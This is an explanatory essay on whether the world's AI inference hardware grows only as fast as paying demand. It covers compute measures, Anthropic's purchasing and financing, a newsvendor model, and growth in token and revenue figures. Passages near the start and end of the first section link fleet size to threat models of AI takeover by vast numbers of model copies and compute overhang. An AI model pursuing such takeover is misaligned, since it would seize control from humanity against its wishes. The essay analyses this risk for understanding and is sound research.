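# Commercial demand and the growth of AI inference capacity

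## What an AI inference fleet is, and the argument about paying demand

An AI inference fleet is the set of installed computer chips that can run trained AI models at a given time, whoever owns them. The chips sit in data centers, and most belong to a few very large technology companies, which buy them largely because they expect customers to pay for what the models produce. According to a simple argument, if companies buy capacity to serve customers, the world's fleet can grow only about as fast as businesses and households adopt AI, and its growth will stall if revenue falls short of what the buyers hoped. The argument matters outside the industry because some accounts of how AI systems could escape human control involve millions of copies of a model working at once, and every copy needs hardware.

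### Training, inference and tokens

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers called weights. To train one, a developer runs huge amounts of text, and later practice tasks, through the network and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the output. For a leading model, this takes many thousands of chips and weeks of work. The weights stay fixed once training ends. Inference is the use of the trained model to answer a user's request, with chips computing the answer from the request and the fixed weights. The developer pays for training once per model and for inference with every request.

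Models read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much AI hardware exists and what it can do, describes how chips process a request in two stages. In the first, prefill, the chips process all the request's tokens in parallel and store intermediate results in memory. In the second, decoding, they generate the answer one token at a time, and for each new token they read the model's weights from memory again. Epoch AI works through the example of Kimi K2.6, a freely downloadable Chinese model with about a trillion weights, which fill some 500 gigabytes.

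Reading 500 gigabytes of weights to produce one token for one user would be very wasteful, so operators group users together. A rack of 72 Nvidia chips reads the weights once to produce the next token for everyone in the group. In Epoch AI's idealized model of short requests, the rack's total output rises until it serves about 870 users at once. Beyond that, arithmetic speed limits output, and adding users only makes each one wait longer. An AI copy, meaning one running instance of a model, therefore shares a rack with many others instead of having its own chip.

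Longer requests cut output sharply. Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips by the end of 2025, roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimated that if all of them ran only this model, they could produce 20 billion output tokens a second with requests of 8,000 tokens, but 500 million with requests of 128,000 tokens, which are typical of AI agents that work through large bodies of code. Because the same hardware's output can differ by a factor of forty, tokens are a poor measure of the fleet's size, though they are a good measure of the work it does.

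Training and inference largely run on the same chips. OpenAI split its computing capacity roughly evenly between the two in 2025 (counting research experiments as training), after giving research and training the larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). On those figures, OpenAI could, at least on paper, have about doubled the capacity that served its users by halting research and training. Some chips are more specialized. Groq's have found a niche in very fast inference, while Nvidia keeps the general market, according to Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026). But most of the world's AI chips can switch between training and inference, so the inference fleet includes chips currently used for training.

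### Two ways to measure capacity

AI chips differ so much in computing power that analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI chose 8-bit arithmetic because the major developers now use it widely for both training and inference.

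The H100-equivalent is based on chip specifications and suits training better than inference, because it captures arithmetic speed, which usually limits training, but leaves out memory speed, which usually limits decoding. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Jason Li (2026) proposed an index that adds memory and the communication between chips. Li reported in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the fleet's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. Tracking the fleet in H100-equivalents alone may therefore miss a good part of the growth in what it can do for users.

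Companies more often state capacity in gigawatts of electric power. One AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, and a data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips because servers, networks and cooling also need electricity. By late 2025 the world's AI data centers had reached tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Gigawatts understate growth in computing capacity because newer chips do more with each watt. OpenAI's capacity grew roughly ninefold in gigawatts, from about 0.2 at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the same expansion was seventeenfold in H100-equivalents, from about 100,000 to 1.7 million.

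### Stock, additions and use

The stock is all the hardware in place at a given date. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put cumulative sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Fewer were running, because a chip takes weeks or months to go from delivery to operation. The working total was about 16 million assuming a lag of one quarter, or about 12 million assuming two. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, but sales have grown so fast that old chips make up little of the total.

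Additions are what buyers install, or in most data sets what they buy, over a quarter or a year. The stock tripled in 2025, which implies that about 13 of the 20 million H100-equivalents arrived that year. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, though they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. But shipments of Google's TPUs through its supplier Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That quarter's shipments equaled a tenth of all the AI computing power bought worldwide by the end of 2025.

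The figure of 20 million is for the end of 2025, and the stock has grown since. If purchases in 2026 follow the trend of 2.5-fold growth, buyers will add about 33 million H100-equivalents that year, bringing cumulative sales to a little over 50 million. This extrapolation could easily be off by several million.

The distinction between stock and additions matters when someone claims that growth will stall, because the fleet can become much larger even during a slump that ruins chip sellers. If purchases had stayed at 13 million a year after 2025, the stock would still have risen by two thirds in 2026 and by another 40% in 2027. If purchases had halved, the stock would still have grown by a third in the first year.

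Use, or utilization, is the share of the stock that is working at a given moment, and it is the hardest of these quantities to observe. The term is also ambiguous, because a rented chip may sit idle overnight and a chip that is busy all day may spend much of its time waiting for data. When Epoch AI fitted its model of inference to 111 benchmark runs on Nvidia hardware, the chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. Epoch AI also compared its worldwide range of 500 million to 20 billion output tokens a second with an estimate by the publication Exponential View that all providers together process about 5 billion. The two figures are hard to compare because the second probably mixes input with output tokens, much of the real traffic goes to models smaller than Kimi K2.6, and many of the chips were busy with training. The comparison suggests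 that the hardware could have handled the short-request traffic of the time with capacity left over, but it can't be used to calculate a utilization rate.

### Owners and renters

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The industry calls these five companies hyperscalers. Google alone held about a quarter of the total.

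The best-known AI developers mostly rent their chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. OpenAI rents chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic chiefly from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. They rent much of this capacity under multi-year contracts. Some chip owners also rent. Meta owns a large fleet and rents more from Google, while Microsoft rents chips from smaller cloud companies and rents them out to its own customers. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay xAI, a direct competitor, up to $15 billion a year for a data center of about 300,000 H100-equivalents and part of another.

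Hyperscalers also use their chips for their own research and for products such as search and ad ranking, so a chip in the fleet may not be serving a paying AI customer. When an AI developer does rent the chips, the two companies share the risk. The hyperscaler pays for the chips, and the developer commits to years of rent out of revenue it mostly has not earned yet.

### The argument in five premises

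Paying demand here means use of AI that customers pay for at prices that cover the cost of serving it. Economic embedding means how much firms, governments and households rely on AI for work they could not quickly do without it.

1. Companies buy AI computing capacity to serve paying demand.
2. The size of the fleet therefore follows the economic adoption of AI.
3. The fleet's growth therefore stalls if AI revenue disappoints.
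4. Large fleets therefore exist mainly in worlds where AI is deeply embedded in the economy.
5. Arguments for AI takeover that need huge numbers of AI copies must therefore assume such a world.

Li and Bye (2026) make a claim close to premise 1 in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. They describe the hundreds of billions of dollars a year that companies spend on chips and data centers as a bet that the hardware will run agents able to do work that people do today. Calling it a bet changes the premise somewhat, because buyers order capacity before the customers exist. Their purchases are driven by expected demand, which is the paying demand they forecast for when the chips come online. Forecasts can far exceed adoption, and premise 2 is false for as long as they do.

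On premise 3, Epoch AI holds that whether the present buildout is a bubble depends largely on whether there will be enough demand for it. That is a weaker claim than saying that growth stalls when revenue falls short of expectations. A buyer with other sources of profit can keep buying through a bad year, and even after a sharp cut in purchases, the fleet keeps growing for a while because the remaining purchases add to the existing stock.

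The published claim closest to premises 2 and 4 concerns the rate of growth. Spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI points out that the leading developers have been expanding faster than the industry as a whole, and that if this continues, they could within a few years take up most of the capacity that others now use. Their growth might also slow before then. Once they had taken up that capacity, they could keep quadrupling their computing power every year only if the industry more than doubled its spending annually, which would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically. The reasoning seems sound, but it ties continued rapid growth to a transformed economy. It does not settle how much an economy must depend on AI before it can support a fleet of a given size, and premise 4 requires an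 answer to that.

Premise 4 also goes further than premise 2 supports. Customers can pay a great deal for a service they could drop next month. A software company with a large bill for AI coding tools has adopted AI in every sense that matters to a chip buyer, but it might still be able to do the work by hand. So adoption could be much more widespread than dependence, and a fleet built on a mistaken forecast could be larger than either would justify.

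AI takeover means AI systems gaining control over humanity's future against human wishes, suddenly or by degrees. In some accounts, the danger comes partly from numbers, because a model no more able than a skilled person poses a different sort of threat when a hundred million copies can work day and night. Li and Bye estimate how many copies could run at first in *Counting AGIs*. By their estimate, the chips produced over the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents running on today's most capable models. Much then depends on whether the hardware already exists when a dangerous model first appears, a situation known as a compute overhang. If the five premises hold, an overhang of that size comes only with an economy that already relies on AI, so a takeover by vast numbers of copies would happen among institutions that have years of experience with AI and depend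 heavily on it. If the premises fail, the copies could arrive in a society that has barely begun to use AI.

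## How companies decide how much computing capacity to buy

Premise 1 is that companies buy AI computing capacity to meet demand from paying customers. But an AI developer has to order that capacity long before it knows how much its customers will want. In a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, why a company that expected such powerful AI so soon was not buying more compute. Amodei responded by explaining how he approaches the decision.

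### Ordering a year or two ahead

Amodei started from Anthropic's revenue, which had grown about tenfold a year, from almost nothing to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9 billion or $10 billion in 2025. A data center takes a year or two to build or reserve, so at the start of 2026 Anthropic had to decide what it would need in late 2027. Two more years of tenfold growth would bring revenue to $1 trillion a year, and on that forecast the company could commit to $1 trillion a year of compute. Amodei said that if revenue then came to only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy.

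In that scenario, Anthropic would fail even though its revenue had grown eightyfold in two years. Slower growth would leave a larger shortfall. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would reach $250 billion, a quarter of the bill. If the tenfold growth came a year late, revenue would be $100 billion.

The example is extreme because the company spends all of its expected revenue on compute, which leaves no room for error. A company with wide profit margins can survive a larger mistake. Amodei made this point in December 2025 at the DealBook Summit, a business conference, where he called the range of possible revenues a "cone of uncertainty", according to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*. He did not know whether Anthropic's revenue would reach $20 billion or $50 billion the following year. His rule, quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO sees a looming economic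 risk*, was to buy only as much compute as Anthropic could pay for even in the 10th-percentile scenario, so that there was no more than about one chance in ten that revenue would be too low to cover the bill.

### Amodei's model of a year's purchase

Amodei showed Patel how profit depends on the forecast by describing a developer that pays $100 billion a year for compute and plans to use half of it for customers and half for research. The half used for customers brings in $150 billion, or three dollars for each dollar spent on that half, which leaves $50 billion after the developer pays for all its compute. Amodei called this a toy model with inexact numbers, and it leaves out salaries and other costs.

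By the time customers arrive, the developer can no longer change its $100 billion in compute spending, so demand only determines how the compute is split between customers and research. The middle row of the table below shows Amodei's case, and the other two rows use the same three-to-one ratio.

| Compute that customers use | Revenue | Compute left for research | Revenue minus all compute costs |
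|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $90 billion | $70 billion | −$10 billion |
| $50 billion | $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $70 billion | $210 billion | $30 billion | $110 billion |

When demand is weak, the developer loses money but has plenty of compute for research, whereas strong demand brings a large profit but leaves less compute for research. Amodei even said that a company profits when it has underestimated demand, though in his own numbers a correct forecast is also profitable.

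The half of compute used for research is hard to reconcile with premise 1, because no customer pays for it directly. Amodei said that each use of compute needs the other. A developer that used all its compute for research would have no revenue, so it could not raise money or sign contracts for the next year's compute, while one that did no research would fall behind and lose its customers. Research compute therefore depends on demand from paying customers for models that do not exist yet.

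Research can also take far more than half of a company's spending on computing. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports figures from Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a public share offering. In the first half of that year, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers' tokens and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research, so only about a fifth of the total went on serving customers.

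### Why not buy far more?

Amodei expected AI systems at the level of Nobel Prize winners, a "country of geniuses in a data center", probably within one to three years. Patel argued that anyone who believed this should want the largest data center they could buy. People earn about $50 trillion a year in wages, and Patel would happily spend $5 trillion on compute to run such a workforce. If established companies were slow to adopt the systems, the systems could start companies, or the developer could use them to build better AI.

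The objection to premise 1 is serious because a developer whose AI can earn money without waiting for other firms to adopt it no longer needs their adoption to justify buying the hardware.

Amodei answered that the risk was timing. He was fairly confident about the technology but much less sure how soon trillions in revenue would follow. It might take one year, two or conceivably five. An AI could invent a drug quickly, but companies would still have to test it, get it approved and manufacture it, and even the COVID-19 vaccines took a year and a half to reach everyone. If the geniuses arrived in mid-2028, a company that had ordered $10 trillion of compute for mid-2027 would go bankrupt, though the industry couldn't produce that much. Patel pointed out that a rival might buy $1 trillion of compute a year while Anthropic bought $300 billion. Amodei conceded that the rival would gain something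 but thought it might well go bankrupt first.

He also thought the industry as a whole was already heading for the sums Patel had in mind. He estimated that it was building 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and would roughly triple that each year, reaching perhaps 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 to 15 billion a year per gigawatt, that comes to between $3 trillion and $4.5 trillion a year.

Amodei's reply is convincing about how large an order one company can survive, since the bill may arrive before the income. The extra compute might still be useful. A company with large profits from other businesses can wait longer for that income, and such companies were planning to spend far more in 2026. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) lists capital spending plans of $200 billion at Amazon, up to $185 billion at Alphabet (Google's parent company), and up to $135 billion at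 Meta.

### The newsvendor rule

In economists' standard model of a seller who must order before knowing demand, a newspaper vendor buys copies in the morning, and any left unsold by evening are worth little or nothing. *Robust knapsack ordering for a partially-informed newsvendor with budget constraint* (Boonstra, van Eekelen and van Leeuwaarden, 2023) gives the textbook solution, then extends it to sellers who know little about demand.

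Suppose each copy costs c and sells for p, and the vendor can get s for an unsold one. The vendor has ordered q copies and is considering one more. Let F(q) be the probability that demand is at most q. The extra copy then stays unsold with probability F(q), for a loss of c − s, and sells with probability 1 − F(q), for a gain of p − c. The vendor should keep adding copies until the expected loss equals the expected gain, which happens when

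F(q) = (p − c)/(p − s).

Buying compute is a similar problem, since nobody can store an idle hour of chip time and sell it later. The following example is an illustration, not an estimate of any company's behavior. In Amodei's model, a dollar of compute brings in three dollars from customers, so p = 3 and c = 1. If unused compute is worth nothing, s = 0 and F(q) = 2/3, so the developer should buy enough to have a two-in-three chance of meeting all its demand. This is more than the median forecast requires, because buying a dollar too little compute loses two dollars of profit, twice the loss from buying a dollar too much.

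At DealBook, Amodei mentioned revenue figures of $20 billion and $50 billion but gave no probabilities. If every figure between them were equally likely, a developer following the rule would buy enough capacity for $40 billion of revenue.

Researchers can use spare compute, though. If a dollar of it is worth 50 cents to them, s = 0.5 and the target rises to 0.80. The value per dollar falls as the amount of spare compute grows. Amodei described the returns to research as logarithmic, meaning that each further step of progress requires multiplying the compute. If spare compute were always worth what it cost, s would equal c, F(q) would be 1, and the developer should buy enough to meet the highest demand it could imagine. Patel argued for something close to this.

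The risk of bankruptcy gives companies a reason to buy less compute. A crude way to include it is to add an expected bankruptcy loss, b, to the cost of each unused dollar of compute, which changes the rule to F(q) = (p − c)/(p − s + b).

| Assumption, with p = 3 and c = 1 | F(q) | Revenue to buy capacity for |
|---|---|---|
| Unused compute is worthless | 0.67 | $40 billion |
| Research makes unused compute worth half its cost | 0.80 | $44 billion |
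| Unused compute is worthless and each dollar of it adds a dollar of bankruptcy loss | 0.50 | $35 billion |
| Research value and bankruptcy loss together | 0.57 | $37 billion |

In practice, bankruptcy is more like a sudden large loss than a cost that rises steadily with excess compute, and Amodei's 10th-percentile rule caps the total compute purchase. On the same assumed range, revenue has a one-in-ten chance of falling below $23 billion, so a developer with no cash in reserve could afford at most $23 billion of compute. If it used half of that compute for customers, it could serve $34.5 billion of revenue. Serving the $40 billion in the table, with an equal amount of compute for research, would take $26.7 billion of compute, so the cap cuts the purchase by about a seventh.

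The target also depends heavily on the profit margin. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was nearly seven times the cost of serving customers, which would put the target at about 0.85. But Kahn also reports Anthropic's statement that it earns more than two dollars for each dollar it spends on computing infrastructure, a broader measure of cost. At exactly two dollars, the target would be 0.50. If competition forced token prices down, a developer following this rule would lower its target even if its usage forecast stayed the same.

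### Long commitments and customers who can leave

Unlike a newspaper vendor, who places a new order every morning, Anthropic signs contracts that run for years. In an amended filing of November 2, 2026, the company put its purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. About half falls through 2030 and almost all the rest between 2031 and 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Eight days later, another amendment raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

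Some of these contracts are take-or-pay, meaning Anthropic must pay for a minimum amount of capacity whether or not it uses it. The minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft alone total $276.2 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), although Anthropic pays only as the companies deliver the capacity.

Nearly a quarter of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments comes from arrangements that Anthropic or its suppliers can still terminate, or that will start only if certain conditions are met. Anthropic's contract to rent xAI's data centers runs through May 2029, but either side can also end it on 90 days' notice, according to a filing by xAI's parent company, SpaceX, quoted in Willison (2026). The $895.4 billion excludes contracts without fixed dollar amounts, on which Anthropic expects to spend another $150 billion to $175 billion.

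Anthropic's customers have committed to spend much less than Anthropic itself has. In the first nine months of 2026, 79% of its revenue came from usage-based charges, and many contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, according to Kahn. That is little more than 1% of the spending it had committed to by November. Anthropic has been trying to narrow the gap by offering cheaper tokens to companies that sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments.

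So far, customers have mostly stayed and bought more. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that existing customers spent about nine times as much as the same customers had a year earlier. That is very strong evidence of demand, but the models improved quickly that year and many firms were only starting to use them, so no one can expect spending to keep growing at that rate until 2045.

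Anthropic has committed to pay $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, roughly a year's revenue at its third-quarter pace. Without further growth, its revenue would cover little beyond those payments. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's cash at $131 billion, enough for nearly two years of payments at that rate. The commitments then rise to an average of about $115 billion a year until the end of 2030, and Anthropic can meet them comfortably only if demand keeps growing.

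### Lenders and shareholders

Anthropic can rent most of this hardware instead of buying it. Investors can lend the money to buy it, relying on Anthropic's promise to pay rent, so they have to make their own forecast of Anthropic's revenue.

In November 2025, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, while its revenue was running below $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply the following spring. In the largest deal, lenders committed $34.5 billion to a company created to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the debt, and the lenders have a claim on the chips if the rent stops. They release the money in about 16 stages as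 the equipment arrives, so the debt never far exceeds the hardware they could seize.

Broadcom, which supplies the chips, agreed to cover most of any shortfall on $30 billion of the debt. The largest group of lenders with that protection accepted 5.75% interest. Lenders of the remaining $4.5 billion, who lack that protection and are repaid last, receive 8.5%. Developers are using $15.2 billion of debt to build five data centers for Anthropic, and Google similarly supports the rent on them.

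Interest raises the cost of compute (c in the newsvendor rule), but with Amodei's margins the effect is small. A 10% rise in c lowers the target from 0.67 to 0.63. Whether lenders will lend at all matters far more, and that depends partly on how much they could sell the chips for if Anthropic stopped paying. The most likely reason for Anthropic to stop paying would be a slump in AI demand, which would also lower the price of used chips, so the collateral would lose value just when lenders needed it. Backing from Broadcom and Google partly offsets this weakness. But both companies profit when Anthropic takes more TPUs, so they have a reason to support orders that a lender alone would refuse.

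Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading developers' growth in computing power. The case shows that lenders will finance hardware on the basis of revenue that does not exist yet. But it involves a single developer whose revenue then grew about fivefold in five months, so it is weak evidence of how lenders would behave after a bad year.

Shareholders have more reason than lenders to favor a large, risky order, because a lender can earn no more than the agreed interest, while a shareholder can lose only the price of the shares and has no upper limit on gains. Shareholders' money also absorbs losses before lenders' money does. In mid-November Anthropic proposed to sell shares for up to $64.35 billion and to raise a further $26 billion in a separate placement, according to EconoTimes. The buyers will have little say over how much compute the company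 orders. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake elects most of the board. Outside shareholders influence the decision mainly through the price they will pay for the shares, which affects how much money is available to absorb losses.

### When the forecast is wrong

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes the outlook for demand as extremely uncertain and as the key variable in AI firms' decisions. If firms build too much, the business becomes less profitable and markets may fall sharply, but if they build too little, their services become worse or less reliable and users go to competitors.

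Anthropic bought too little compute in 2026. By May its revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year, close to the higher of the two figures Amodei had mentioned in December, with seven months of the year left. Every target in the newsvendor table would have left the company short of compute. Rijo reports that it made up some of the difference with short-term compute commitments, which cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts.

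One company can buy too much computing capacity while another buys too little. In May, xAI had enough spare capacity to rent some to Anthropic, which suggests that xAI had built more than it could profitably use itself. Those chips count toward the world's total whichever company uses them, so the total depends on all the buyers' forecasts combined.

Premise 1 holds if it refers to expected demand. Companies buy capacity for the customers they expect a year or more ahead, and for research that later customers' payments will have to fund. Their solvency and lenders' willingness to lend limit how far they can act on an optimistic forecast. If the forecast proves wrong after the capacity is built, the chips stay in the fleet, and under take-or-pay terms the developer keeps paying for them even if the customers never come.

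## How AI usage, paid adoption and revenue have grown since 2023

Premise 2 is that the size of the fleet follows the economic adoption of AI. Testing this requires a record of what customers did, separate from the forecasts companies use to order chips. AI providers publish how many tokens they process, developers report their revenue to investors, and both announce how many people and firms use their products. All these numbers have grown enormously since 2023, but at very different rates. Revenue is the closest measure of paid demand, but it is a poor measure of how many people or firms rely on AI.

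### Tokens processed

Google has published the longest series of monthly token totals. In *I/O 2026*, its chief executive, Pichai (2026), put the total at 9.7 trillion tokens in spring 2024, roughly 480 trillion a year later and more than 3.2 quadrillion (3,200 trillion) in May 2026. The total rose about fiftyfold in the first year and about sevenfold in the second. On earnings calls, Google reported 980 trillion for July 2025 and 1.3 quadrillion for September. The volume therefore doubled in about three months in mid-2025 and has doubled about every six months since September 2025.

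Much of this volume does not come from paying users. Google's programming interface (API), which developers and companies use to build its models into their own software, processed about 19 billion tokens a minute in May 2026. That is about 820 trillion a month, a quarter of the total. Google's own engineers used another 3 trillion tokens a day in AI developer tools, up from half a trillion in March. Most of the rest presumably runs inside Google's consumer products. The largest of these is AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above search results, with more than 2.5 billion monthly users, many of whom were looking for links rather than a summary.

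API usage is the closest measure of paid use among the token counts Google discloses. It reached 22 billion tokens a minute by the company's second-quarter earnings call, up 120% in six months, according to *AI Token Demand is Shattering Forecasts* (Kindig, 2026). At that pace, it would grow nearly fivefold in a year.

Other providers disclose less. Microsoft reported processing more than 100 trillion tokens in the first quarter of 2025, five times as many as a year earlier. Kindig gives more recent figures for two smaller companies. OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch between many companies' models, grew from 5 trillion tokens a week to 25 trillion in the six months to May 2026. Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, grew from 10 trillion a day in October 2025 to 40 trillion in mid-July 2026. The July rate equals about 1.2 quadrillion tokens a month, more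 than passed through Google's API.

Nobody has a reliable worldwide token count. In May 2026 Goldman Sachs estimated 5.6 quadrillion tokens a month. Kindig's figure for July is about 11 quadrillion, and two months of growth are unlikely to explain the whole difference. Adding up the providers' own numbers would not give a reliable total either, because when a request passes through a marketplace to a cloud company, both companies can count it.

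### Why tokens are a poor measure of demand

Token totals usually combine the text a model reads (input) with the text it writes (output), although the two differ greatly in cost and price. Anthropic charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Sonnet 5.5, one of its cheaper models, according to *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra. At those prices, a request in which a coding agent reads 100,000 tokens of a program and writes 1,000 tokens of changes costs 21 cents, while a 500-token chat message with a 1,000-token reply costs 1.1 cents. The agent's request contains 67 times as many tokens but brings in only 19 times as much money. The gap is wider in practice because Anthropic discounts input that an agent sends repeatedly.

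Agents make many such requests for each task. Kindig cites an Anthropic estimate that multi-agent systems use up to 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and Stanford research that found coding agents use about 1,000 times as many as ordinary chats about code. Models that reason at length before answering also use more tokens. Their share of OpenRouter's traffic rose from almost nothing at the start of 2025 to around 60% near the end of that year. Since early 2024, the average prompt on OpenRouter has grown fourfold and the average answer threefold. Token volume could therefore have grown several times over with no new users.

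Using more tokens often lets AI do more, since an agent that reads a whole program can do work that a chatbot can't. But a better model may need fewer tokens for the same job. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that customers' cost per task was about 40% lower with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5, according to Anthropic's share filing. Token counts alone can't show whether models are doing more work or just working less efficiently.

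Models also differ in size, and a token from a small model takes much less computing than one from a large model. Vercel, which routes developers' requests to different models, found in August 2026 that Anthropic's models accounted for 65% of the spending on its service but 30% of the tokens, according to The State of AI. Customers therefore paid, on average, more than four times as much per token for Anthropic's models as for all others.

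The contrast is sharpest for Chinese developers. In mid-July 2026 their models held all of the top five places on OpenRouter and six of the top ten, as Fortune (2026) reported. Yet China's six leading AI firms together earn only about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Ranking developers by tokens on OpenRouter would put the Chinese companies ahead, while ranking them by revenue puts them far behind. (OpenRouter itself warns against reading its token counts as spending.)

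### Run rate and booked revenue

Booked revenue is what a company earned over a completed period. A run rate scales up a recent month or quarter to a full year, so for a fast-growing company it is much higher than revenue over the past twelve months. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of $9 billion but booked only $4.6 billion that year, according to its filing. The two are easy to confuse. The State of AI relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic had booked about $10 billion in 2025, which is more than twice the filing's figure and close to the December run rate. The revenue history that Amodei gave Patel also matches year-end run rates.

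*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) tracks the run rates of the two largest developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. The table uses the combined totals from this source. OpenAI's figures for the ends of 2024 and 2025 are those totals minus Anthropic's figures.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Combined | Growth since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | $2 billion | $0.1 billion | $2.1 billion | |
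| End of 2024 | $5.5 billion | $1 billion | $6.5 billion | 3.1-fold |
| End of 2025 | $21 billion | $9 billion | $30 billion | 4.6-fold |
| August 2026 | $40 billion | $65 billion | $105 billion | 3.5-fold in about eight months |

The combined column is the most informative, because part of Anthropic's growth came from overtaking OpenAI rather than from new demand. Even so, growth accelerated for two years while revenue became fifty times larger. Technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely grow by more than 100% a year, according to You and Bye. OpenAI's revenue was $28 million in 2022, the year it launched ChatGPT.

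Anthropic's booked revenue was $41 million in 2023 and $386 million in 2024, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). It grew more than ninefold in 2024 and almost twelvefold in 2025. Quarterly growth was less even. Fortune (2026) reported revenue of $787 million for the second quarter of 2025, and Rijo reported $1,382 million for the third. The first- and fourth-quarter figures are calculated by subtraction from totals that Sacra takes from the filing. OpenAI's figures for 2026 come from The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*, which relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal.

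| Quarter | Anthropic, booked | Growth on previous quarter | OpenAI, booked | Growth on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.38 billion | | | |
| Q2 2025 | $0.79 billion | 109% | | |
| Q3 2025 | $1.38 billion | 76% | | |
| Q4 2025 | $2.04 billion | 48% | | |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | 132% | $5.7 billion | 36% |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% | $6.7 billion | 18% |

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed steadily through 2025, and then the growth rate almost tripled within one quarter. A forecast extrapolated from the trend in December 2025 would have been far too low. You and Bye suggest that the jump came when coding agents became good enough for much more work, around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 late that year. They compare it with ChatGPT, which increased OpenAI's revenue more than tenfold before growth settled at about threefold in 2024. On this reading, each large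 improvement in capability starts a surge in buying that later levels off, and the long-run growth rate depends on how many such improvements remain. Anthropic's growth did slow again in the third quarter of 2026.

OpenAI's two sets of figures are less consistent. Four times its second-quarter revenue is about $27 billion, but You and Bye put its run rate above $40 billion in August. These could both be right, because OpenAI launched new models in July and its run rate rose about 20% that month, according to the Chinese business writer 张 (2026) in *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了*. Two months of growth at that pace would close most of the gap. However, one of the Journal's reporters complained that OpenAI had been giving out vague annualized numbers, and one strong month is not enough to estimate a year's revenue reliably.

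The companies also count revenue from cloud platforms differently. When a customer buys tokens through a platform such as Amazon's, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only the share it receives from the platform. This matters a good deal because, as *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports, nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The difference makes Anthropic look larger relative to OpenAI, but it can't explain much of either company's growth unless the share of sales made through cloud platforms changed sharply.

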